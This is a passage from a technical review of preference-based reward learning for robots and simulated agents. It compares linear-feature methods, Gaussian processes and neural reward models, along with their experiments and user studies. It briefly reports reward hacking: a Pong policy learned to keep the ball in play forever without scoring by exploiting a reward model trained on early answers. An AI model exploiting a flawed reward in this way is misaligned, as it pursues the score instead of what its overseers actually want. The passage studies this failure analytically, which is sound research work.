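The methods need different amounts of feedback mostly because their rewards take different forms. Sadigh and colleagues' car learns five weights, while the 2017 paper's reward network for a simulated robot has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between those layers alone. Features also make each answer more informative. A robot that already measures closeness to laptops can learn something about every path near a laptop from one answer about one path, whereas a network first has to learn from examples that laptops matter.

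Training the networks takes less human time than one might expect from these numbers, because people compare short clips. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, whose experts judged whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

The 2017 paper's neural networks can learn preferences that nobody has written as a feature, which a robot limited to given features can't do. For example, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they didn't know how to write a reward. But the paper's standard robot tasks are weak evidence that networks are necessary, because their true rewards were simple quadratic functions of the robot's measurements. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks.

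Networks are also easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and the reward model may score that behaviour wrongly because nobody has judged anything like it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to keep the ball in play forever without scoring. A planner will also exploit a wrong weight, but the result is easier to foresee and diagnose. For example, if the weight on height is too negative, the robot carries everything too low.

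The robotics groups also had more reason to limit the number of questions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari player took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, they saw little to gain from asking fewer questions. A kitchen robot has one user with limited patience, and it can't practise for thousands of hours without wearing out or breaking something, so it is worth using more computation on each question.

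### Between the two

Some roboticists tried to relax the assumption that the reward is linear in its features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, keep a short list of features but let the reward be any smooth function of them. Like Daniel and colleagues, they use a Gaussian process, which assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Because the Gaussian process also estimates uncertainty, the robot can still choose questions by information gain.

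They tested this with a robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each of ten users secretly assigned scores to the targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward can only favour extremes of speed and angle, so it cannot favour a target in the middle. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of a user's other answers, against 62% for the linear reward. On average, users rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear reward's 3.4.

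The task suited the new method because the linear reward couldn't represent most users' preferences. Each user answered only five test questions. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up. The new method becomes slow with many features, and people still have to design the features.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used a network to supply a missing feature. They took Sadigh and colleagues' driving task, kept four hand-written features and added a fifth, which a small network calculates from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The robot first learns weights for the hand-written features from answers to active queries. It then trains the network and all the weights together on the same answers.

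Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training and 30 for selecting the best networks. On 75 further questions, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the drivers, by 2% to 21%. The hand-written features already predicted the other driver's answers better than anyone else's. With only the hand-written features, the best trajectory was almost the same for nearly every driver, but adding the extra feature produced some differences.

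One driver's network gave the highest values when the car was just to the left of the other car. It gave the same value whether the car was slightly ahead or slightly behind, because it received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two positions, they found that this driver preferred to be ahead. The designer therefore still influences a learned feature, because the network can use only the measurements it is given.

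These results also conflict with a common estimate of how many comparisons networks need. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) write that network rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, and they cite the 2017 paper and Katz and colleagues among their examples of such rewards. But the 2017 paper used at most 5,500 per task, and Katz and colleagues trained on 70 per driver. The number needed depends heavily on how much the network has to learn on its own.

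### Preference training for large robot policies

Many robotics groups now start from vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations. Since 2024, several groups have added training on preferences, combining parts of both approaches.

The Bradley–Terry loss has carried over most completely, sometimes without a separate reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply it directly to a policy called OpenVLA, using a method from language model training. They define the reward of a trajectory by how much more likely training has made it:

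reward = β × log(chance under the new policy / chance under the original policy)

Here β limits how far the policy moves from the original. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred trajectory and less likely to produce the other. In 300 trials on a real robot, the policy succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% after training on demonstrations alone.

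Those trajectories were ranked automatically rather than by people. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, and a language model writes formulas for the cost of each stage, for example to penalise collisions. These formulas in effect replace the features that a designer wrote. The ranking combines the costs with whether the attempt succeeded and how likely the policy was to produce it.

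Researchers have also combined corrections with comparisons. Ordinary comparisons are hard to collect on a real robot because it can't undo an action, such as knocking over a cup, and try another from the same position. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need pairs. When a person takes over the robot, the method labels the person's actions as desirable and the robot's previous ten actions as undesirable, then trains on these separate labels with a different loss.

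In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the original policy to generate the missing half of each pair. For each moment of a takeover, the policy generates the actions it would have taken from the same state, and the person's actions are assumed to be better. Each comparison covers ten time steps, or a third of a second. A network learns from these pairs to score actions, and its scores steer the policy without changing the policy's parameters. To keep the scores from steering the policy too strongly, training penalises steep changes in score and discourages steering close to expert demonstrations.

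With 50 takeover recordings per task, each containing only two to five seconds of correction, success at inserting plugs and connectors rose from 69% to 90.5%. Training the policy to imitate the same takeovers gave 84.5%. The advantage over imitation is 12 more successes in 200 trials, which could be due to chance.

Other groups use comparisons to train a general reward model for many robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Their team includes Bıyık and Bobu from the earlier robotics work. Their program generates the comparisons itself, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds.

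Comparisons helped because failed attempts are hard to score but easy to rank below successes. The researchers tested how well the model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in new settings, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.31 when it learned only to estimate progress, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 with failed attempts included. Reinforcement learning with the model's rewards raised a policy's success rate on one real task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. *VLP* (2025) also trains a model to judge videos against written instructions. But these models learn which attempt does the task better, and their data doesn't include an individual user's preferences, such as keeping cups away from laptops.

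Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) focus more on individual preferences in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which cites both the 2017 paper and Sadigh and colleagues. They argue that asking which trajectory is better overall is often confusing. For example, a robot serving toast may use its fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. They therefore let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and compare two whole trajectories on each. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels. Each answer took about half as long as an ordinary comparison, because people watched the videos once for several answers.

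A single network learns to score a trajectory on any quality described in words. These qualities serve as features, but users name them and the network learns to measure them. The researchers avoid the 2017 paper's kind of reinforcement learning, which needs too much practice for a real robot. They train the policy on recorded attempts and their scores, then request behaviour with high scores. Across four real tasks, the method's average success rate was 38 percentage points above that of the next best method. Users can also change the requested scores without retraining, much as they could change the weights in a linear reward.

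*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) transfers such preferences to new tasks, but learns them from labelled demonstrations instead of comparisons. The labels record choices such as where to grasp an object. A trained recogniser then labels the demonstrations of a new task, so they don't need labelling by hand. When given several preferences at once, the policy followed them 93.8% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the baselines.

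Careful selection of questions has carried over least. Zhang's and Liang's systems generate their own comparisons, and Xia's and Tang's wait for a person to take over. Torne and colleagues ask people questions, but their algorithm has no rule for choosing the most informative ones, which they describe as a complementary line of work.

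## Experiments scored against a known standard

To score a learned reward exactly, researchers can hide a reward function from the learner and have a program answer questions as a user with that reward would. They can also have experts rate a large set of trajectories in advance, then check whether the learner ranks them in the same order. Both approaches make experiments easy to repeat, so researchers can run a method several times and remove its parts one by one to see which matter.

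### Ranking trajectories that experts had rated

Jain and colleagues scored learning algorithms' trajectory rankings against expert ratings that the algorithms never received. They set 35 household tasks for the PR2 and 16 grocery checkout tasks for Baxter, and experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 grocery trajectories from 1 to 5. Some tasks, such as pouring water, depended mainly on the object in the gripper. Others depended on surrounding objects, as when carrying water past a laptop, or on people nearby, as when moving a knife.

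The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from web search that gives more weight to the top of a list. It divides each trajectory's rating by a number that grows with its position, adds up the results and compares the total with that of the best possible list:

nDCG for the top k = [sum of rating / log₂(position + 1) over the robot's top k] / [the same sum for the best possible list]

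Suppose experts have rated five trajectories 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the robot's top three are the ones rated 3, 5 and 1.

| Position | Divide by | Robot's list | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 → 3.00 | 5 → 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 5 → 3.15 | 4 → 2.52 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 → 0.50 | 3 → 1.50 |
| Total | | 6.65 | 9.02 |

The robot scores 6.65 / 9.02, or 0.74, for its top three, and 3 / 5, or 0.60, for its first choice alone. The first-choice score matters most when the robot acts unsupervised, and the top-three score matters most when a supervisor picks from a short list. A perfect ranking scores 1. In this example, a robot that put the worst trajectory first would still score 0.2 for its first choice, and one that chose at random would average 0.6.

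The next table gives the scores for the first choice, with scores for the top three in brackets. All the scores are averages over 20 rounds of feedback for methods that started untrained.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 (0.39) | 0.38 (0.40) |
| Planner with hand-coded preferences | 0.57 (0.57) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.45 (0.46) | 0.54 (0.55) |
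| Coactive learning | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.78) |

The paper's text reports the hand-coded planner's 0.44 as a score for the top three, but its table lists it as the score for the first choice. Coactive learning scores much higher on either measure.

Hand-coding worked fairly well where the preferences were easy to write down. On grocery tasks that depended on surrounding objects, its first choice scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for coactive learning. On grocery tasks with people nearby, it scored only 0.33, hardly better than the planner that ignored preferences, while coactive learning again scored 0.90.

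Maximum margin planning normally learns from good demonstrations, but this experiment had none. Jain and colleagues gave it the same feedback as the coactive learner, and it treated each improved trajectory as the best possible one, so it accumulated contradictory examples. The researchers favoured it by choosing one of its settings after seeing the results. It did well on household tasks that depended on the carried object, scoring 0.83 against 0.93 for coactive learning, but on those with people nearby it scored only 0.36 against 0.78. The experiment shows that treating a slight improvement as optimal harms learning, but not that improvements teach a robot more than good demonstrations would.

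To test generalisation, the researchers trained the robot on similar tasks, then changed the object it carried, its surroundings or both. In all three cases, the trained robot started with better rankings than an untrained one. Changing both was hardest. With more feedback, the untrained robot caught up, so the earlier training saved the user some corrections but didn't improve the final result.

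A fully supervised algorithm, trained on the experts' ratings on other tasks, was a stronger baseline. It outperformed the coactive learner at first, but on average the coactive learner overtook it after about five rounds of feedback on the new task. The supervised algorithm couldn't improve during those rounds without expert ratings for the new task.

The researchers also varied the quality of the feedback. When the user could only pick the best of five random trajectories, the robot learned more slowly than when the user chose from the top of the robot's ranked list, but it still improved, which fits the regret bound.

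### Recovering hidden weights in a driving simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested active queries on a simulated user with hidden weights for the five driving features. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the experiment in detail. The user always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The score, called alignment, measures how closely the candidate weights in the robot's belief point in the same direction as the true ones:

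alignment = average over the belief of [(candidate weights · true weights) / (length of candidate × length of true weights)]

The dot means multiplying matching weights and adding up the results. Alignment starts at 0, when every direction is equally likely, and reaches 1 when the belief has converged on the correct direction.

Sadigh compared the full method, which builds each question from scratch to remove the most volume from the belief over reward weights, with two simpler versions. The version without active choice drew two sets of weights from the current belief and showed the best trajectory for each. This is a stronger baseline than random driving because both trajectories are sensible under some plausible reward. The version without synthesis chose the most useful question from a fixed sample.

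The full method was significantly better than both the version without active choice (t = 122.4) and the version without synthesis (t = 35.4). The t-statistic measures the average advantage relative to its uncertainty. Each test used 2,000 pairs of measurements, so dividing by the square root of 2,000 gives average advantages of about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. This suggests that choosing questions well mattered more than building them from scratch. The results are probably less certain than the t-statistics imply, because many of the measurements probably come from successive questions in the same run and so aren't independent.

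After 200 questions, the belief was concentrated near the true weights. Few users would answer that many questions to set five numbers, although a robot may need far fewer answers to drive acceptably than to learn accurate weights.

Sadigh also ran a version in which the questions didn't have to correspond to real driving, so the program could pick any difference in features. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesizing them was no better than searching a fixed set. Differences in five features form a fairly small space, which a sample can cover.

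Bıyık and Sadigh tested the same method of building questions one at a time on more simulated tasks, and it was not always better. It learned the most per question in an artificial system where the program could set every feature directly, but did poorly in a lunar landing game and a ball-tossing task. They suspect the optimiser got stuck on weak questions. The method was also slow, taking 79 seconds per question for driving and 189 for a simulated swimmer, compared with roughly 4 to 6 seconds for their batch methods. The timings somewhat favour the batch methods because those methods chose from half a million pairs of trajectories sampled beforehand.

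### Learning games and movements without seeing the score

Christiano and colleagues used standard tasks that already had a programmed reward. They hid this reward from the policy and had a program use it to compare clips. They then measured how much of the programmed reward the trained policy earned and compared that with the amount earned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which received the reward at every step.

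The researchers also removed other clues about the goal. A simulated robot's trial normally ends when it falls over, which would give the policy information about falling. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the policy had to learn from the comparisons. In the games, they blacked out the score on the screen.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks, using 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers about which of two trajectory clips was better. With 700 answers, the policies nearly matched those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success.

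The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert it came close but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up, though it improved considerably and often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Both approaches failed on Enduro, a racing game, because a policy that tries random actions rarely overtakes another car. The Atari results are averages of three runs per game and the robot results are averages of five runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

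### Answers collected too early

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered, using 700 simulated answers for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. Collecting all the answers at the start of training was one of the worst changes. The policy then kept changing while the reward model's data did not, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward.

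In Pong, a player gains a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. When the reward model learned only from early answers, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same long rally indefinitely. A policy early in training often misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about winning them.

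This failure is important because the simulated user answered every question correctly according to the true reward, and the policy still learned to do something pointless. Nobody had compared the clips that would have exposed the gap. New questions about the policy's current behaviour helped, but better answers to the early questions wouldn't have.

The method learned much less from each answer when the user compared single moments of robot motion instead of clips. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the exact total reward of each clip, even though exact totals contain more information. This was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. In the games, where rewards were of similar size, neither kind of data was consistently better. Daniel and colleagues had preferred ratings to comparisons because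 a rating contains more information, but these results show that a learner can't always use it.

### When choosing questions does not help

Christiano and colleagues also tested choosing questions at random instead of picking clips on which their three networks disagree. Random questions worked better on some tasks. In Sadigh's driving experiment, by contrast, actively choosing questions gave a large advantage, but the method had only five weights to learn and tracked uncertainty about them in much more detail. Networks can also disagree about a clip because it shows strange behaviour that has little to do with the task.

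Later work suggests that the rule for choosing questions was part of the problem. Zhou and Bıyık compared five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. When the program chose questions by information gain, all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. When it used disagreement or entropy, which favours questions whose answers are hardest to predict, at least one method in each case did worse than with random questions.

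Even a good rule for choosing questions may not help much. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from users with several objectives, compared random clips with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than necessary. Choosing uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests a similar result for language models. Active choice is well supported for rewards with a few weights, but its value for neural networks depends on the task and the rule.

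### Users who behave as the learner expects

A simulated user usually follows the same choice model that the learning algorithm uses. In Sadigh's experiment, the user's true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the five features that the car measured. The user also made no mistakes, although the algorithm's model allowed for them. The experiment shows that the method can find such weights if they exist, but it can't show that real drivers have preferences of this form or that five features are enough to describe them.

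The 2017 paper's networks had to learn the form of the reward, which makes its test harder in one respect. But the simulated user judged each clip by adding up the reward at every step, as the reward model does, whereas a person might judge a clip mainly by how it ends. The simulated user also never made mistakes, although the method assumes that 10% of answers are random, so these experiments hardly test whether that assumption helps.

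The ratings that Jain and colleagues collected are better evidence about the form of the reward, because they came from people who weren't following a formula, so a weighted sum of features could have failed to reproduce their rankings. However, the ratings reflect particular experts' tastes, so a robot that ranks trajectories as they do may still disappoint someone else.

Researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives each simulated answer one of five imperfections from an earlier benchmark, B-Pref. The simulated user may choose with some randomness, pay more attention to the end of a clip, give the wrong answer, skip the question or call the clips equal. This tests a wider range of behaviour, but the imperfections are still researchers' guesses about how people answer.

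The difference between simulated and real answers can be large. Zhou and Bıyık generated their main data with the Bradley–Terry model, which their reward models also assume. When they switched to answers from a crowd of people, none of the five methods predicted them well. They attribute this to disagreement among the people, since each method is designed to learn a single set of preferences.

Simulated users can also answer questions that people find confusing. *CRED*, which varies the robot's environment to get more informative answers, was tested against a baseline that showed random trajectories in random environments. The baseline was competitive on a navigation task with simulated users, but human participants found its trajectories harder to compare. Simulation can't show this difficulty because a simulated user's answers are computed directly from the true reward.

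### Why the scores can't be ranked

The main experiments have no task or measure in common.

| | Jain and colleagues | Sadigh | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving household and grocery items | Driving near another car | Controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games |
| Known standard | Expert ratings | Hidden weights on five features | Programmed reward |
| What the score measures | Order of the trajectories | Direction of the learned weights | Reward that the trained policy earns |
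| Feedback | 20 rounds | 200 comparisons | 350 to 1,400 comparisons per robot task, up to 5,500 per game |

A ranking score of 0.89 therefore can't be compared with an alignment of 0.89. Alignment also doesn't determine how well the robot behaves. In the cup example, weights of (−1, −0.15) have an alignment of only 0.57 with the true weights (−1, −2), but they lead the robot to choose path B, the right one. Weights of (−0.9, −0.7) have an alignment of 0.90, but they lead the robot to the wrong route after the furniture moves. The amounts of feedback aren't comparable either, because only the car and the Cornell robots started with given features.

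A fair comparison would give a linear method and a neural network the same task, simulated users and number of answers. Some recent studies come close. *CRED* tested several methods with ten simulated users on a lunar landing game, a robot arm carrying coffee across a table and a delivery robot. Its final reward estimates had correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true reward, while a baseline inspired by the 2017 paper levelled off at about 0.6. But that baseline used linear weights, not a neural network. It trained a policy on the average of its belief over those weights and showed trajectories from that policy. It was also confined to one environment, so it couldn't learn about features that didn't vary there. The result supports changing the environment, but provides little evidence about whether linear rewards are better than networks.

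*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) trained both a network and a linear reward, but used them to evaluate a way of learning features rather than to compare the two. Zhou and Bıyık tested five methods on the same tasks, but all five used networks. The closest comparison is still the one by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, in which a linear reward learned faster when the true reward was linear and a Gaussian process did better when it wasn't.

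## Studies with people who taught a robot or a simulated agent

Simulated users can't show whether a type of feedback is easy to give or whether people like what the robot learns from it. Most studies with people are small, and their results depend heavily on who decided how the robot should behave and what the researchers used for comparison.

### A few minutes per task

Seven undergraduates with no connection to the research taught the Cornell robots, five on Baxter and two on the PR2. Jain and colleagues gave them ten tasks of varying difficulty, one at a time, and told them to keep giving feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory. The students then rated trajectories from 1 to 5, including those learned from their own feedback, those learned from other students' feedback, and those chosen by the supervised algorithm that had learned from experts' ratings.

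The table gives the averages for each Baxter user.

| User | Picks from the ranked list, per task | Corrections of the arm, per task | Minutes per task | Rating of own trajectories | Rating of other students' trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

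Tasks took 5.5 minutes on average. User 1 took the longest, which the researchers attributed to the user's strict preferences and early trouble with the system. They expect that showing the top trajectories side by side, instead of one after another, would save time.

The robot overtook the supervised algorithm in the students' own ratings after about five rounds of feedback, the same number as in the test that used experts' ratings. Users 4 and 5 gave the supervised algorithm low scores, possibly because their preferences differed from those of the expert who had supplied its training data.

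The students picked from the list more often than they moved the arm, so Jain and colleagues conjecture that picking is easier. This is weak evidence, because a student may need several picks to get the effect of one arm correction. A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study taught by demonstration, so the results don't show that improving a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one, which was the main argument for the method. They do show that people can train a seven-joint arm in a few minutes by picking trajectories and moving the arm, which the researchers call a proof of concept.

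The PR2 results are even weaker evidence about beginners. Both users already knew the software, because its on-screen interface requires experience. The researchers noticed that people found it harder to correct a point on a screen than to move Baxter's arm, so they reported training times only for Baxter.

### Little sign of personal preferences

One reason to learn from the user is that people may want different things. The Baxter users rated their own trajectories an average of 0.6 points higher than other students' trajectories. Jain and colleagues conclude from this difference that preferences varied, but only marginally.

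However, 0.6 is the average size of the differences, regardless of direction. Users 1 and 4 rated other students' trajectories higher than their own, and counting those differences as negative lowers the average to about 0.2. User 4 also gave an average rating of only 3.0 to trajectories that were supposed to have satisfied them. Perhaps most people have the same preferences in these tasks, such as keeping a knife away from a customer. One person's corrections would then serve other people well, but the study provides little evidence that the robot adapts to individuals.

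Sadigh had a similar result with driving. Each participant answered ten questions about which of two simulated trajectories they preferred. The program started from a reference belief about the reward weights and updated it with that person's answers. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so Sadigh asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, driving based on the learned weights and on two altered versions, one changed slightly and one changed a lot. These ratings tested whether the learned weights were better than very different ones and, as a harder test, whether they were the best among similar ones.

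Participants preferred the driving from the learned weights, but most ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh concluded that the study didn't yet show that people could use the method to personalise a car, and blamed this on the features and the simulator. The later study by Katz and colleagues is further evidence that the features were a cause, since its four hand-written features produced almost the same driving for nearly everyone.

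The shared starting belief may have contributed too, since ten answers can change the weights only by a limited amount. That belief may also have favoured sensible driving already, and the participants didn't rate driving based on the starting weights, so we can't tell how much of their approval was due to their own answers.

### Pushing the arm towards a set goal

Bajcsy and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown preferences by setting the goal themselves. They recruited five men and five women aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. None had used the robot before, a seven-joint arm called the JACO2. After a practice task, each participant corrected the arm as it carried a cup in three tasks:

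- The robot tilted the cup, and the participant had to keep it upright.
- The robot carried the cup too high, and the participant had to bring it closer to the table.
- The robot carried the cup over a laptop, and the participant had to move it away.

Participants did each task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that yielded and then returned to its original path. The order of the two robots varied between participants. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired path, and asked them to get the robot to follow the desired one with as little intervention as possible.

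The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the arm, and it came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). These tests appear to treat the 120 attempts as separate observations, although only ten people made them, so the p-values are probably too small. But the survey analysis used one score per person for each robot, and most of its differences were very large. In the table, scores run from 1 to 7, and higher is better.

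| What the survey measured | Robot that returned to its path | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what the participant wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with the participant | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The participant could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Participants did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable than the ordinary one, or its responses significantly less surprising. One participant praised the learning robot for working out what they cared about, but another wrote that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". The ordinary robot pulls back to the same path every time, which is annoying but easy to learn. Participants did slightly better on their second attempt with the ordinary robot, but not with the learning robot.

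The goal the researchers chose made teaching easier than it would be at home. Participants had seen the correct path and knew exactly what was wrong with the robot's. The robot already had a feature for what they needed to correct, and only that feature's weight was wrong. Someone with a new robot might feel that the arm is moving badly without knowing what they would prefer. The study shows that people can convey a clear, simple objective by pushing, and that they like a robot that remembers it. The baseline couldn't learn at all, so the study doesn't show whether pushing is better than demonstrating or answering questions.

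### Correcting one thing or several

The follow-up study used tasks in which people could easily teach the robot something by accident. Losey and colleagues recruited 12 people, 11 with technical backgrounds, to compare a robot that updated every weight after a push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The arm carried a cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

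When both height and angle were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the learned weights significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, this method better preserved the cup's angle, which was already right, but the height ended up further from the goal. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would not have changed the height weight.

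In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants reported that it was better at learning what they meant and that they had less to undo. But they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task, and they didn't spend less time pushing the arm or use less force. The arm's paths were about equally good overall. The main benefit was therefore in what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more if it went on to repeat the task.

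Participants knew which version they were using, because the researchers had explained the difference so they wouldn't have to work it out during the task. This knowledge could have influenced the survey answers, though not the measured changes in the weights.

### Contractors who judged clips

Most of the teachers in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues were paid contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm. They took three to five seconds on average to answer each question, and 30 minutes to five hours in total for each task. The researchers used 700 human answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, then measured how much of the hidden programmed reward the policy earned.

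Like Bajcsy's participants, the contractors worked towards a goal set by the researchers, and their instructions described what counted as good behaviour. For the one-legged robot, for example, they were told to judge clips first by how well its centre moved to the right and, if two clips were roughly tied, to choose the one with the higher centre. For the games, the contractors first played for five minutes themselves. The experiments therefore show that people without technical knowledge of the system can apply a short description of a goal to thousands of clips. They don't test whether the method can learn what the contractors themselves would like.

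On all but one of the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. They worked better on Ant, a four-legged robot, partly because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped the policy learn. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

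In the games, 5,500 human answers often trained the agent about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same game sometimes judged clips differently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so many answers could come from a short period of training when the policy's behavior varied little.

In the game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This gave the policy something to learn from early on, and it outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning with the programmed reward. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Clips of one to two seconds save time, but the researchers think that such short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge.

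The results with human answers are less certain than those with simulated answers. Each comes from a single training run, whereas the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. The researchers attribute irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who didn't follow the usual schedule. On two of the eight robot tasks, an author gave the answers because time was short.

### Backflips and the price of an answer

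The standard tasks have programmed rewards, so nobody needs human feedback to solve them. To show what the method could add, Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function:

| Behaviour | Answers |
|---|---|
| A one-legged robot does repeated backflips and lands upright | 900, in less than an hour |
| A two-legged robot runs forward on one leg | 800, in less than an hour |
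| A car in Enduro stays level with other cars | About 1,300 |

The researchers answered these questions themselves. The backflip is good evidence that comparisons can teach a complex movement that is hard to describe in code. It is not evidence that a beginner could teach one in an hour, because the researchers knew how the method worked and could recognise what it needed to learn. They had no true reward to measure the results against, so they published videos. The robot performs the backflips consistently, but the car sometimes makes mistakes when the background changes.

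Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari player cost $25 for computing and $36 for labour. They based the first figure on about a day's use of a machine rented at $700 a month, and the second on roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage to give 5,000 answers. Halving the number of answers would save $18 of the $61 total, which is why they saw little to gain from asking fewer questions.

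The estimate leaves out the time researchers spent on work such as writing instructions and arranging shifts. It also treats human time only as an expense. At the same wage, the 5.5 minutes a Baxter user spent on a task would cost about 66 cents, but for a robot's owner, the money matters less than whether they would be willing to spend that time whenever they wanted something done differently.

### Which questions people can answer

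Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people gave comparisons much more consistently than numerical scores, especially for the simulated robots and the new behaviours. They give no figures for this difference, so the finding is best read as a report of practical experience.

Bıyık and colleagues found that users reported questions chosen by information gain to be easier than those chosen by volume removal, both in simulation and with a real Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm on a mobile base. Experiments with simulated users suggest that these questions are particularly easy at the start of learning, when the robot knows least about the user. Easier questions take less effort to answer and also help the robot learn, because users are less likely to answer them wrongly.

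Even an easy choice between two trajectories doesn't show how strongly the user prefers one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the choice with a slider, so that a user can indicate a slight or a strong preference. Using the slider takes more effort than choosing between two buttons, but each answer provides more information.

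Palan and colleagues tested DemPref, which combines demonstrations and comparisons, with 15 people. Each taught a Fetch robot a reaching task in about 30 minutes, steering the arm remotely for the demonstrations. Participants rated the robot as more successful at learning what they wanted than one trained by a standard demonstration-only method, and they preferred training with DemPref.

The result supports using comparisons alongside demonstrations, but not in place of them. Remote steering is also one of the more awkward ways to demonstrate a motion, because the controls often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. The demonstration-only method might have been more competitive if people had guided the arm by hand.

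Palan and colleagues also argue for using comparisons because people may not want a robot to behave as they do. They cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. Even a perfect demonstration of such a person's driving would teach the car the wrong preference. When people compare trajectories, they judge the robot's behaviour instead of showing their own.

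### What counted as success

The main studies differ in whose goal the robot had to learn and in how the researchers judged the result.

| Study | Who set the goal | What the researchers compared | How they measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Each participant | Participants' own trajectories, other students' and a supervised algorithm's | Ratings, minutes and rounds of feedback |
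| Sadigh | Each participant | Learned weights and altered versions of them | Ratings |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | The researchers | A robot that learned from pushes and one that didn't | Force, contact time, closeness to the goal and a survey |
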